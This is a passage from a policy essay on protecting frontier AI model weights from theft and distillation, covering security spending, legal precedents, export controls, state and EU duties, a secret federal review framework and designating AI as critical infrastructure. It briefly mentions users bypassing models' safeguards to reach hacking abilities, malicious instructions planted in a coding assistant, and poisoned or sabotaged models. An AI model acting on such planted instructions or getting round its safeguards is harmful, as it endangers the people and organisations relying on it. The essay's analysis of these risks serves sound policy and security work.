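The companies can also reply that they cannot reach the higher levels. When explaining the February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's view that SL5 is not currently possible and would probably need government help. That is a good reason for not having reached SL5, but it doesn't explain the gap between SL3 and SL4. Anthropic acknowledged in its February risk report that stopping these attackers requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

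Security that stayed the same while the models became more valuable would be one sign of underinvestment. In the Gordon-Loeb example, if a theft would cost the company $8 billion instead of $2 billion, the amount it should spend in its own interest rises from $216 million to about $532 million. Anthropic excluded much the same attackers in August as it had in February, although it was using a considerably more capable model internally. Thezvi thinks it would be extremely bad if someone stole that model and finds the exclusion of states unacceptable. But the list of excluded attackers doesn't show how much Anthropic spends. It may have spent a great deal more to maintain the same level of protection, since it reports that its computing is spreading across more suppliers and that attackers are improving faster than defences.

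### Whether weights can be protected

Brundage calls people "security doomers" if they think nobody can keep AI systems from a determined state, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts most of their premises. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz despite Iran's serious precautions, in an operation that reportedly cost about $1 billion. But he thinks companies can protect model weights, for two reasons.

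Model weights are very large, and very few people need to handle them. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up about two terabytes. If a data centre limits outgoing data on a connection to one megabyte a second, copying the whole file over that connection takes about 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. Customers and most researchers need only the model's answers, which a company can provide without giving anyone the file.

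Limiting how fast data can leave would not be enough on its own at a busy site, because a service that writes 500 billion words a day sends out roughly three terabytes of text, which is more data than the model contains. The equipment checking outgoing data would have to identify the kind of data as well as the amount. Brundage proposes installing hardware and software at both ends of every cable to let through only approved kinds of data, and having several people watch anyone who approaches the chips.

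He offers two precedents. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, although the weapons must be ready for use at any time. Companies also routinely protect the secret cryptographic keys that secure online trade, even though people all over the world rely on them and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Both comparisons make AI look easier to protect than it is. A cryptographic key is tiny and does one simple job inside a specially built device, whereas the weights of a frontier model have to be spread over a great many chips that are busy all day, often in someone else's building.

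Brundage puts much of his hope in confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even from the owner of the machine that processes it. By his account, the available versions could not yet handle models as large as those companies sell, and nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers. He wants governments and charities to pay for research, and companies to publish their findings so that each doesn't have to solve the problem alone. His case is best read as an argument for attempting protection, since he doesn't show that any frontier company has achieved it.

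He aims to make stealing a model cost much more than building one. That would deter a rich competitor, which could save money by building its own, but not a government that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model. Theft may be that government's only way to get one.

### Whether stolen weights are worth having

Such a government would also have trouble running the model, which leads to a different argument against expensive protection. Newer models get much of their ability from working on a problem for a long time, which takes a lot of computing each time they are used. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if this trend continues, securing weights will matter less, because a thief would still have to pay for the computing.

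How much this helps depends on who the thief is. Suppose a criminal group can spend $100,000 on computing and a state can spend $1 billion.

| Computing needed for one difficult task | Tasks the criminals can afford | Tasks the state can afford |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50,000 | 500 million |
| $200 | 500 | 5 million |
| $20,000 | 5 | 50,000 |

At $20,000 a task, the stolen model is nearly useless to the criminals, but the state can still use it 50,000 times. That is too few to compete with Anthropic for customers or replace a large research staff, but it may be plenty for finding weaknesses in another country's power grid. Expensive computing therefore protects the owner's business better than it protects the public, and it most discourages the criminals, whom the companies can already largely keep out. The price of a given task also tends to fall as chips and software improve, so a state can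 keep a stolen model that is too expensive to use widely today until running it becomes cheaper.

Brundage uses the importance of computing to reach a different conclusion from Ord's. He would give up on protecting most know-how, because it spreads easily and is useful only to people with the hardware to apply it. Most of that hardware runs finished models, so he would concentrate on preventing rivals from getting the weights of the best models. He accepts that some secrets are worth guarding for a while.

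The companies' work on encryption, which the NSA feared China would steal, shows why that exception matters. The agency warned on 2 December 2026 that unpublished findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects much of the world's data, Faisal reports. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged organisations to switch to newer encryption methods as soon as possible. The NSA says foreign states are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption. A state that stole such a finding would not need the model that produced it, so protecting the model's weights would not be enough to keep the finding safe.

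## Legal controls on AI know-how and model weights

The US government has tried to control private research on cryptography. In the 1970s the NSA used patent law to silence inventors, and in the early 1990s officials treated encryption software exports as weapons exports. Nuclear research has been under even stricter secrecy since 1946. The results of these efforts give some idea of what the law can do about AI.

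### Nuclear secrets, secret patents and encryption

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers information about designing and making nuclear weapons, producing the uranium and plutonium for them, and using those materials to generate energy. Restricted data is "born secret", whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. A private physicist who works out a bomb design at home may not tell anyone, even if no official has ever seen it. Someone who shares restricted data to harm the United States can go to prison for life.

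The Act did not keep the bomb from other countries. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 with the help of designs that spies had taken from the wartime project, and Britain tested its own in 1952, although the Act had cut its scientists off from their American colleagues. Producing enriched uranium and plutonium, which requires large plants, was probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of knowledge. Secrecy also held back civilian uses, so in 1954 Congress allowed private companies to see restricted data so that they could build power stations.

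In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information from someone else. No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they are conceived. A similar law for AI would also be harder to draft, because so much AI know-how is dual-use.

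The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower, covering only inventions in patent applications. The patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency objects to disclosure, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts a year, but the office can keep renewing it. Inventors who disobey lose their right to a patent and risk two years in prison. Compensation is available to those who comply. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

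In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act for an encryption device he had designed. The NSA backed down within months, after the university protested. The Act would miss most AI know-how, because a company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never files the patent application that would bring it to the government's attention.

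The attempt to control encryption failed more visibly. In the early 1990s American companies could usually sell only weak encryption abroad, with 40-bit keys short enough for an intelligence agency to try every possibility. In 1995 a researcher in France broke one in eight days. Strong encryption was spreading anyway. Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program, PGP, reached the internet in 1991 and soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally take abroad and scan into a computer.

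The policy also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use the old export-grade encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in his favour. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be speech under the First Amendment. The panel found that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained this speech because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

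*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. The original panel had also stressed that its decision was narrow and left open the status of code that only machines read. Model weights resemble such code because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn the developer's ideas. A researcher who wants to publish a training method therefore has a stronger free-speech claim than a company that wants to publish weights.

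### Trade-secret and espionage law

Stealing an AI company's trade secrets is a crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which prosecutors used against Linwei Ding. The law allows up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. Since 2016, owners have also been able to sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Both laws cover model weights and know-how, provided the information is valuable because others don't have it and the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.

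These laws impose only that condition on the owner, and a company near SL3 would almost certainly meet it. A court would consider whether the company took reasonable care of its own property, not whether a theft could endanger hospitals. The laws therefore protect a commercial lead, which encourages research, but the harm to outsiders remains an externality.

The law also has gaps. It is legal to discover a trade secret independently or by studying a product obtained honestly, so a developer suing over distillation would probably have to show that the rival used improper means, such as false accounts. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. An engineer who does so may not lawfully share the old employer's secret methods, but the old employer will have trouble proving that it happened. American courts also can't imprison a hacker who stays in China.

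### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the first American export rule for model weights. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A developer needed a licence from the Commerce Department to send them abroad, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule also set security conditions for storing weights abroad. Deliberately breaking export rules can lead to 20 years in prison.

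The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, instead refers to a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, companies never had to apply for a licence to export weights under the rule.

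The 2025 rule addressed an externality. A developer might want to run its model in a foreign data centre because electricity is cheap there, without considering what its own country would lose if the weights leaked. However, a licence controls only the transfers that an owner chooses to make, not theft. The storage conditions were the part of the rule most likely to prevent theft.

The government used export law again in June 2026, this time to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement applied worldwide and included the company's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown, another American company had warned officials that users could bypass the models' safeguards and gain access to the models' full hacking abilities.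 Anthropic could not block foreigners alone at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It then withdrew all the restrictions after a review with the company, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. The official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

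The department's legal authority was doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a customer's question is probably not a release, because the customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Giving a foreigner the weights would probably count as a release. The department could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release. An exemption in the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States weakens that argument, because it covers the machine-readable form of ordinary software even though a skilled person can, with effort, work out the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order that month.

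Controlling weights alone would not stop people abroad from getting sensitive information from a model. Just Security points out that someone in a country under export restrictions could ask a publicly available American model for missile guidance code without obtaining its weights. To prevent this, a government has to control access to the model or make the developer block such requests, and either measure affects far more people than a rule about transferring weights.

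### Why export control ends at publication

Export licensing is useful while a few identifiable companies hold the only copies of a model's weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, copies can spread as the encryption program PGP did, and a foreign buyer no longer needs an American exporter.

American export rules generally exempt published software, and the 2025 rule on model weights exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since controlling them would have achieved little. As open models improve, an exemption like this covers more closed models.

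American export law also does little to restrict weights that a Chinese company trains and publishes itself. The US government would need rules on imports, purchasing or use to keep Americans from using Kimi K3, and those rules would raise the free-speech question again.

The government can still act before publication or restrict something other than the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one because they are easier to control than weights, just as uranium was easier to control than bomb designs. Chip controls would restrain a group that needs thousands of chips to run a model at scale, but not one that can do enough damage with a few.

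### The memorandum on distillation

Controls on weights do not prevent distillation, because distillation does not transfer the weights. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded to distillation with a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it commits the government to tell American AI companies who is distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable.

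The memorandum is addressed to federal agencies. It requires nothing of AI companies and sets no penalties for distillers. The security help that the government offered willing companies in June covers "malicious distillation attacks", according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Members of Congress had already introduced a bill on the subject, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to The Next Web.

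According to Defense One (2026), NSTM-4 cites the administration's aim of preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Distillers do benefit from research that others paid for, but stopping them mainly protects American companies' commercial lead. The memorandum also mentions an externality, which is that distillers can produce models without the original's safeguards.

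Its first two commitments address free-riding among the American companies, because government coordination could reduce the antitrust risk that Dean Ball saw and make the companies more willing to share warnings.

### Security duties in California, New York and Europe

California, New York and the European Union place security duties on AI developers. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's is the RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law more closely. The EU's AI Act states a general duty, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet it.

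| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if they earn over $500 million a year | Largely the same developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
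| Security duty | Publish a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights, and follow it | Similar to California's | Give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Five days for a serious security breach, under the code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

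SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer can comply by following a weak security plan, and it can weaken the plan further if it publishes its reasons. The state attorney general can act only when a company breaks its own rules, fails to publish or report, or makes misleading statements. The law therefore addresses customers' and investors' lack of information more than the externality. Theft of model weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, so a company might not have to tell anyone that a foreign spy had copied its model.

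The European duty comes closest to correcting the externality, because it applies whether or not better security is profitable. Under the code, a developer must name the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. This resembles RAND's SL3. The developer must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. Models less capable than the best open-weight model are exempt. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic says its safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders, and the EU's AI Office may have to decide whether that is adequate.

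Whether a fine changes a company's security decisions depends largely on its size. In the earlier worked example, the level of security that was best for everyone raised the company's costs by about $468 million, so California's $1 million fine could not change its decision. A company with $50 billion in turnover could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, which would change the decision if the company thought the chance of paying the fine was more than 31%. The AI Office would first have to show that the protection was inadequate, and the Act does not set a precise standard.

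The EU's duty also applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe, so a careful company is less likely to lose business there to a careless foreign rival. But a developer can end the duty by publishing its weights.

### The unpublished federal framework

The US government's approach is formally voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the NSA to identify "covered frontier models" using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

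The administration completed the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. These are the only reported precautions against theft, and they might come too late because a spy could copy the weights before the review begins.

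In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the framework a "de facto AI model licensing system". His full case is in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department issued the directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The wider release came only after the administration approved it in July.

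The evidence that OpenAI acted out of fear is circumstantial, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a company that has just seen a competitor switch off its best models has good reason to agree to an official request. According to Semafor, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". If he and Conner are right, export law enforces a framework that has no penalties of its own.

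The framework mainly addresses an externality, the harm that people might do with a newly released model. Early access lets power companies and banks repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model to find them. The framework does much less to prevent theft. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems could itself attract attackers. The government's loss of 22 million personnel records makes that a serious concern.

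Trump's AI framework provides no control over open-weight models after their release, and foreign developers have little reason to take part. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

### Bills before Congress

In December 2026 members of Congress were considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the Remote Access Security Act, which Mayer Brown describes.

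| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Probable effect on theft |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations might reveal weak security, but there would be no federal standard to enforce |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Officials might ask for better security before approving a model, but the thief could strike earlier |
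| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others | Evaluators could see a company's defences during development |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extends export control to remote use of controlled items | Helps the government restrict foreign access, including for distillation, but does not secure the weights |

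Power over a model's release is a poor way to prevent theft, because a company can hold a dangerous model for months without releasing it, and the model could be stolen during that time. Putting evaluators inside companies would do more to prevent theft, especially if they could require changes. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would correct an externality when a model causes harm on its own, but it might not apply when a thief deliberately uses a stolen model to cause harm.

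The FRONTIER Act would also change who is in charge. The NSA's director currently decides which models the framework covers. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the Act, argues that civilians should be responsible for AI governance, according to Fortune (2026). A civilian regulator could explain its decisions more openly, but it would still depend on the NSA for intelligence on what foreign spies were attempting.

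### The cost of secrecy

Secrecy can protect a discovery but slow the research that would have built on it. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 inventions secret, in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) found that the orders kept the inventions out of public view but reduced and delayed later inventions based on them. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. A model may be obsolete within a year or two, but a training method can remain useful for much longer, so an order to keep a method secret could hold back other researchers considerably.

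Rules based on nationality can also restrict a company's own staff. The June order initially applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Researchers who can't use their company's best model get less done, and some might move abroad and take their know-how with them.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge whether the rules are fair. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said of the framework that if only technology companies know what is in the rulebook, "it doesn't work". Conner describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it without public rules or disclosure.

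The framework's secrecy may also protect the leading companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A smaller company may refuse a review if it can't find out what the review involves. Stigler's theory of regulatory capture would predict an advantage for the incumbents, even if officials kept the framework secret for other reasons.

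Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to score well or badly on them and attackers might learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on who must take part, how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal.

The companies' security measures are harder to publish, because a detailed list would help a thief. SB 53 lets developers remove such details from their plans, much as Anthropic did in its August risk report, but the public then has to trust the company's account of its security.

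Independent auditors could reduce this conflict by examining the secrets and publishing only their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to a company's records, staff and systems, including its defences against theft. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few auditors would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would see the full report.

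Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to independent audits in the September accord with the White House, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they are due to hire external auditors by 31 December. An auditor whose income depends on the company has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want other ways of paying auditors and a body that can withdraw their accreditation. They also rank audits on four levels of assurance, and the best current audits reach only the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit.

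## Whether AI should be designated critical infrastructure

One proposal for protecting AI is to designate it as critical infrastructure, which the president could do without Congress. The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, communications and information technology (IT), but AI has no sector of its own. Each sector has at least one federal agency that helps its companies prepare for and recover from attacks.

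### The legal test

A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition depends on how much the country would suffer from the loss, so a private good such as electricity can qualify.

The wording fits disruption and sabotage better than theft. A drone can destroy a data centre, and a hacker can make a model useless by corrupting it, but if someone steals a model's weights, the owner still has a working copy. An argument for designation therefore has to rest on disruption or sabotage, although the help that comes with designation could also protect against theft.

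Congress ordered a review of the list of sectors in 2021. In response, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), proposed four questions for deciding whether to add one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from August 2026 in favour of designating AI, paraphrases them along these lines:

1. Do the assets form a coherent sector that provides common functions to the economy, government or society?
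2. Would disrupting them have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety?
3. Do existing rules and institutions fail to manage the risks across the sector?
4. Would the sector benefit from the coordination that designation offers?

Officials justify the system by what is in effect an externality, because private companies and public bodies own the infrastructure but a much larger population bears the risk if it fails (DHS 2023). DHS can recommend a new sector, and the president decides. The government has kept its framework for reviewing frontier models secret, but it could not do the same with a new AI sector, because the U.S. Code requires it to publish any designation.

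### The proposal of August 2026

In the Americans for Responsible Innovation report, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov call for the president to make AI the 17th critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include every organisation, facility and technology whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. It would have four parts: the models and their software, the data centres, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It would also include other infrastructure built specifically for AI, such as a power plant on a data centre's campus.

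Much of the evidence for designating AI as critical infrastructure shows that people use AI, not that they depend on it. In a 2024 survey, 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week, but an official who drafts letters with a chatbot can still write one without it. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, since before today's frontier models existed, so losing those models would not necessarily stop that work.

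Other examples make a stronger case for designation. The US armed forces have used AI for real-time targeting in operations in Iran, where a sudden failure could kill people. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. Without that error, the attacker could have reached many organisations through one supplier.

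### Model developers

Frontier developers are the easiest part of AI to recognise as a sector, because a handful of companies do the same kind of work and hold the same kind of asset. But a test based on an organisation's main purpose would fit Google and Meta poorly, since they earn most of their money from advertising. The government would have to designate parts of those companies.

Whether a disruption would be debilitating depends on what kind it is. When Anthropic switched off two of its models for everyone in June 2026, customers could turn to its other models or to a competitor's. An outage at one developer is therefore probably bearable for most users, though not for a military unit that has built its systems around one model. Hidden sabotage would be worse, because changing suppliers would not remove a flaw the model had already written into its customers' programs. Kelly and Maksimov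 cite a warning from the US standards agency NIST that when many important decisions depend on the same model, failures are more likely to happen together.

California's law lets a developer choose its own level of security, and the federal framework is voluntary. Kelly and Maksimov conclude that no authority governs the AI sector's risks on the scale its use requires. They are right about American law, but designation alone would not create binding rules.

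Developers would benefit most from coordination with other industries. The NSA already offers security help to willing AI companies, and the Frontier Model Forum lets them exchange warnings with each other. But neither regularly brings developers together with the hospitals, banks and power companies that would need to act quickly if a model turned out to be compromised.

### Data centres

Data centres arguably already fall under too many critical infrastructure sectors. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, told a congressional subcommittee that they are partly in the IT sector and partly in communications, and he wants Congress to make CISA explain where they belong (Montgomery, 2026). Creating an AI sector could add a third sector to the overlap. Officials would also have trouble separating AI data centres from the rest, because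 the same building may hold a bank's records and run an AI model.

The evidence that disruption would be debilitating is stronger for data centres than for developers. In October 2025 a fault in one of Amazon's cloud regions interrupted payment apps, banks, a telephone company and an airline for less than a day, and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. Montgomery expects that sabotage would have caused a longer and more damaging outage. Iran's strikes in the Gulf have since shown that a state will attack such sites. But these cases concern general cloud computing. If a site only trains new models, its failure mainly delays the owner's research, so whether a data centre should be designated depends on what it does for other people.

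Existing arrangements fall short because the government has neglected them. Montgomery testified that the latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015. CISA gave government auditors a newer one in September 2025 but apparently did not put it online. The government could correct this neglect without creating a new sector.

Data centres have the most to gain from coordination, because their owners cannot protect the electricity and communications networks they depend on. The large transformers that serve them can take months or years to replace, and are often in lightly guarded substations. Fibre cables and power lines often follow the same route, so one attack or construction accident can cut both. A cluster of large data centres can also destabilise a region's grid if they all disconnect at once during a disturbance, because demand drops suddenly, so power companies and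 data-centre operators have to plan for this together.

Existing rules leave a larger gap for AI developers than for data centres, but an outage at a data centre would do more harm than one at a developer. This is a reason to consider the two separately, and it weakens the case for a single sector covering everything from chip factories to chatbots.

### What designation brings

A designated sector gets a lead agency, called a sector risk management agency, that helps companies identify threats, assess risks and respond to incidents. Kelly and Maksimov would also have the intelligence agencies study threats to AI and share what they can with the industry. Former DHS official Matt Hayden says in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the government gives priority to designated sectors and offers them security software, help after an attack and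 current intelligence, often for free.

Designation alone does not require a company to reach any level of security. A developer near SL3 could join the new sector and stay near SL3. Montgomery, who wants a sector for space systems, says that designation is "not about regulating the industry". Kelly and Maksimov ask Congress for enforceable security standards as a separate measure, which would be unnecessary if designation created them. Officials in the lead agencies have also said that their work is hindered because companies' participation is voluntary, according to HSToday.

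Free help makes security cheaper, but it doesn't make a company account for the harm a breach would do to others. Without conditions, it could also create moral hazard.

Designation could create a legal duty to report serious incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for companies in designated sectors to report them to CISA within 72 hours, and CISA's rules determine which of those companies are covered. Theft of model weights would probably count, because the law treats a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident. California's law might not require a company to report the same theft if nobody was hurt. The reports would be confidential, but the government would rely less on a company's willingness to admit that a spy had copied its model.

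### Why space and the bioeconomy failed

CISA's 2021 review also suggested considering two other sectors, space and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology), according to Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022). President Biden added neither when he renewed the system in April 2024. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo on key sectors* (2024) notes that the list had not changed in more than ten years.

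Officials said that a separate sector for space made no sense because space was already part of so many others. There was still a serious case for one, because satellites support navigation, finance and the electricity grid, and Russia began its 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a cyberattack on an American satellite company. Officials also thought the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough to justify its own sector.

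Kelly and Maksimov reply that AI qualifies where space and the bioeconomy did not. They argue that regulators already covered much of the space industry, whereas no comparable authority covers AI, and that AI faces unusual threats such as theft of weights and poisoned training data. This is a good answer to the objection to designating the bioeconomy, but it answers the objection to designating space only for model developers, because data centres already belong to other sectors and AI is spreading through all of those sectors. Theft of weights is distinctive, but it is the threat that least fits the legal definition of critical infrastructure.

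### Who would be in charge

Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA should lead the AI sector because it already leads about half of the existing sectors and deals with problems that cross industries. Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over the role, because the Commerce and Treasury departments had taken prominent roles in AI policy and every agency would have to agree on which one was in charge. He had seen the attempt to create a space sector run into the same problem. Such a fight is, if anything, more likely now, because the three main bills in Congress would put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and the NSA runs the classified tests of frontier models.

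Bob Kolasky, a former director of CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects the government to eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. But he warned against telling a new sector to function like the other 16, which he described as "all over the place".

The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found much the same. The lead agencies had to assess the risks of AI in every sector by January 2024, and the report found that none of the assessments measured both how likely a harm was and how severe it would be. The agencies had only 90 days and incomplete instructions, so the results may understate what they can do. Still, an AI company that joined the system could not be sure of getting a capable partner.

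CISA's staff losses add to the doubt. Montgomery cites press reports that the division responsible for working with industry lost as many as 95% of its people. The president's budget proposed cutting another $707 million, although the acting director told staff that CISA would hire more than 300 people for its most important jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

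### ANCHOR-CI and the administration's position

Companies and officials also need a forum where they can talk. For almost two decades they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which could meet in private because DHS had exempted it from the law on open advisory meetings. In March 2025 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, abolished it. The same order ended the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to JD Supra's *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that without CIPAC's legal protection, the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cybersecurity group's findings.

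On 1 July 2026 DHS introduced a replacement for CIPAC, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It has four kinds of council, for single sectors, for threats that cross sectors, for industries that don't fit neatly into any sector, and for regions. The councils advise the government and cannot set rules. Industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC, but CISA's director now has the final say over members.

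ANCHOR-CI makes a new AI sector less necessary. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee suggests a cross-sector council on AI threats. Hayden adds that CISA's director can place individual companies in existing sectors. The government could therefore put OpenAI and Anthropic in the IT sector and bring them together with power companies and hospitals through such a council, without having to define an AI sector or decide who should lead it.

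It is unclear how freely AI companies would talk under ANCHOR-CI. FDD reports that it keeps CIPAC's legal protections, while Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that it drops protection against liability. The two may partly be describing different protections. DHS did exempt the new councils from the open-meetings law, but a private meeting can still lead to an antitrust case. That risk matters particularly to AI companies because they are few and compete fiercely.

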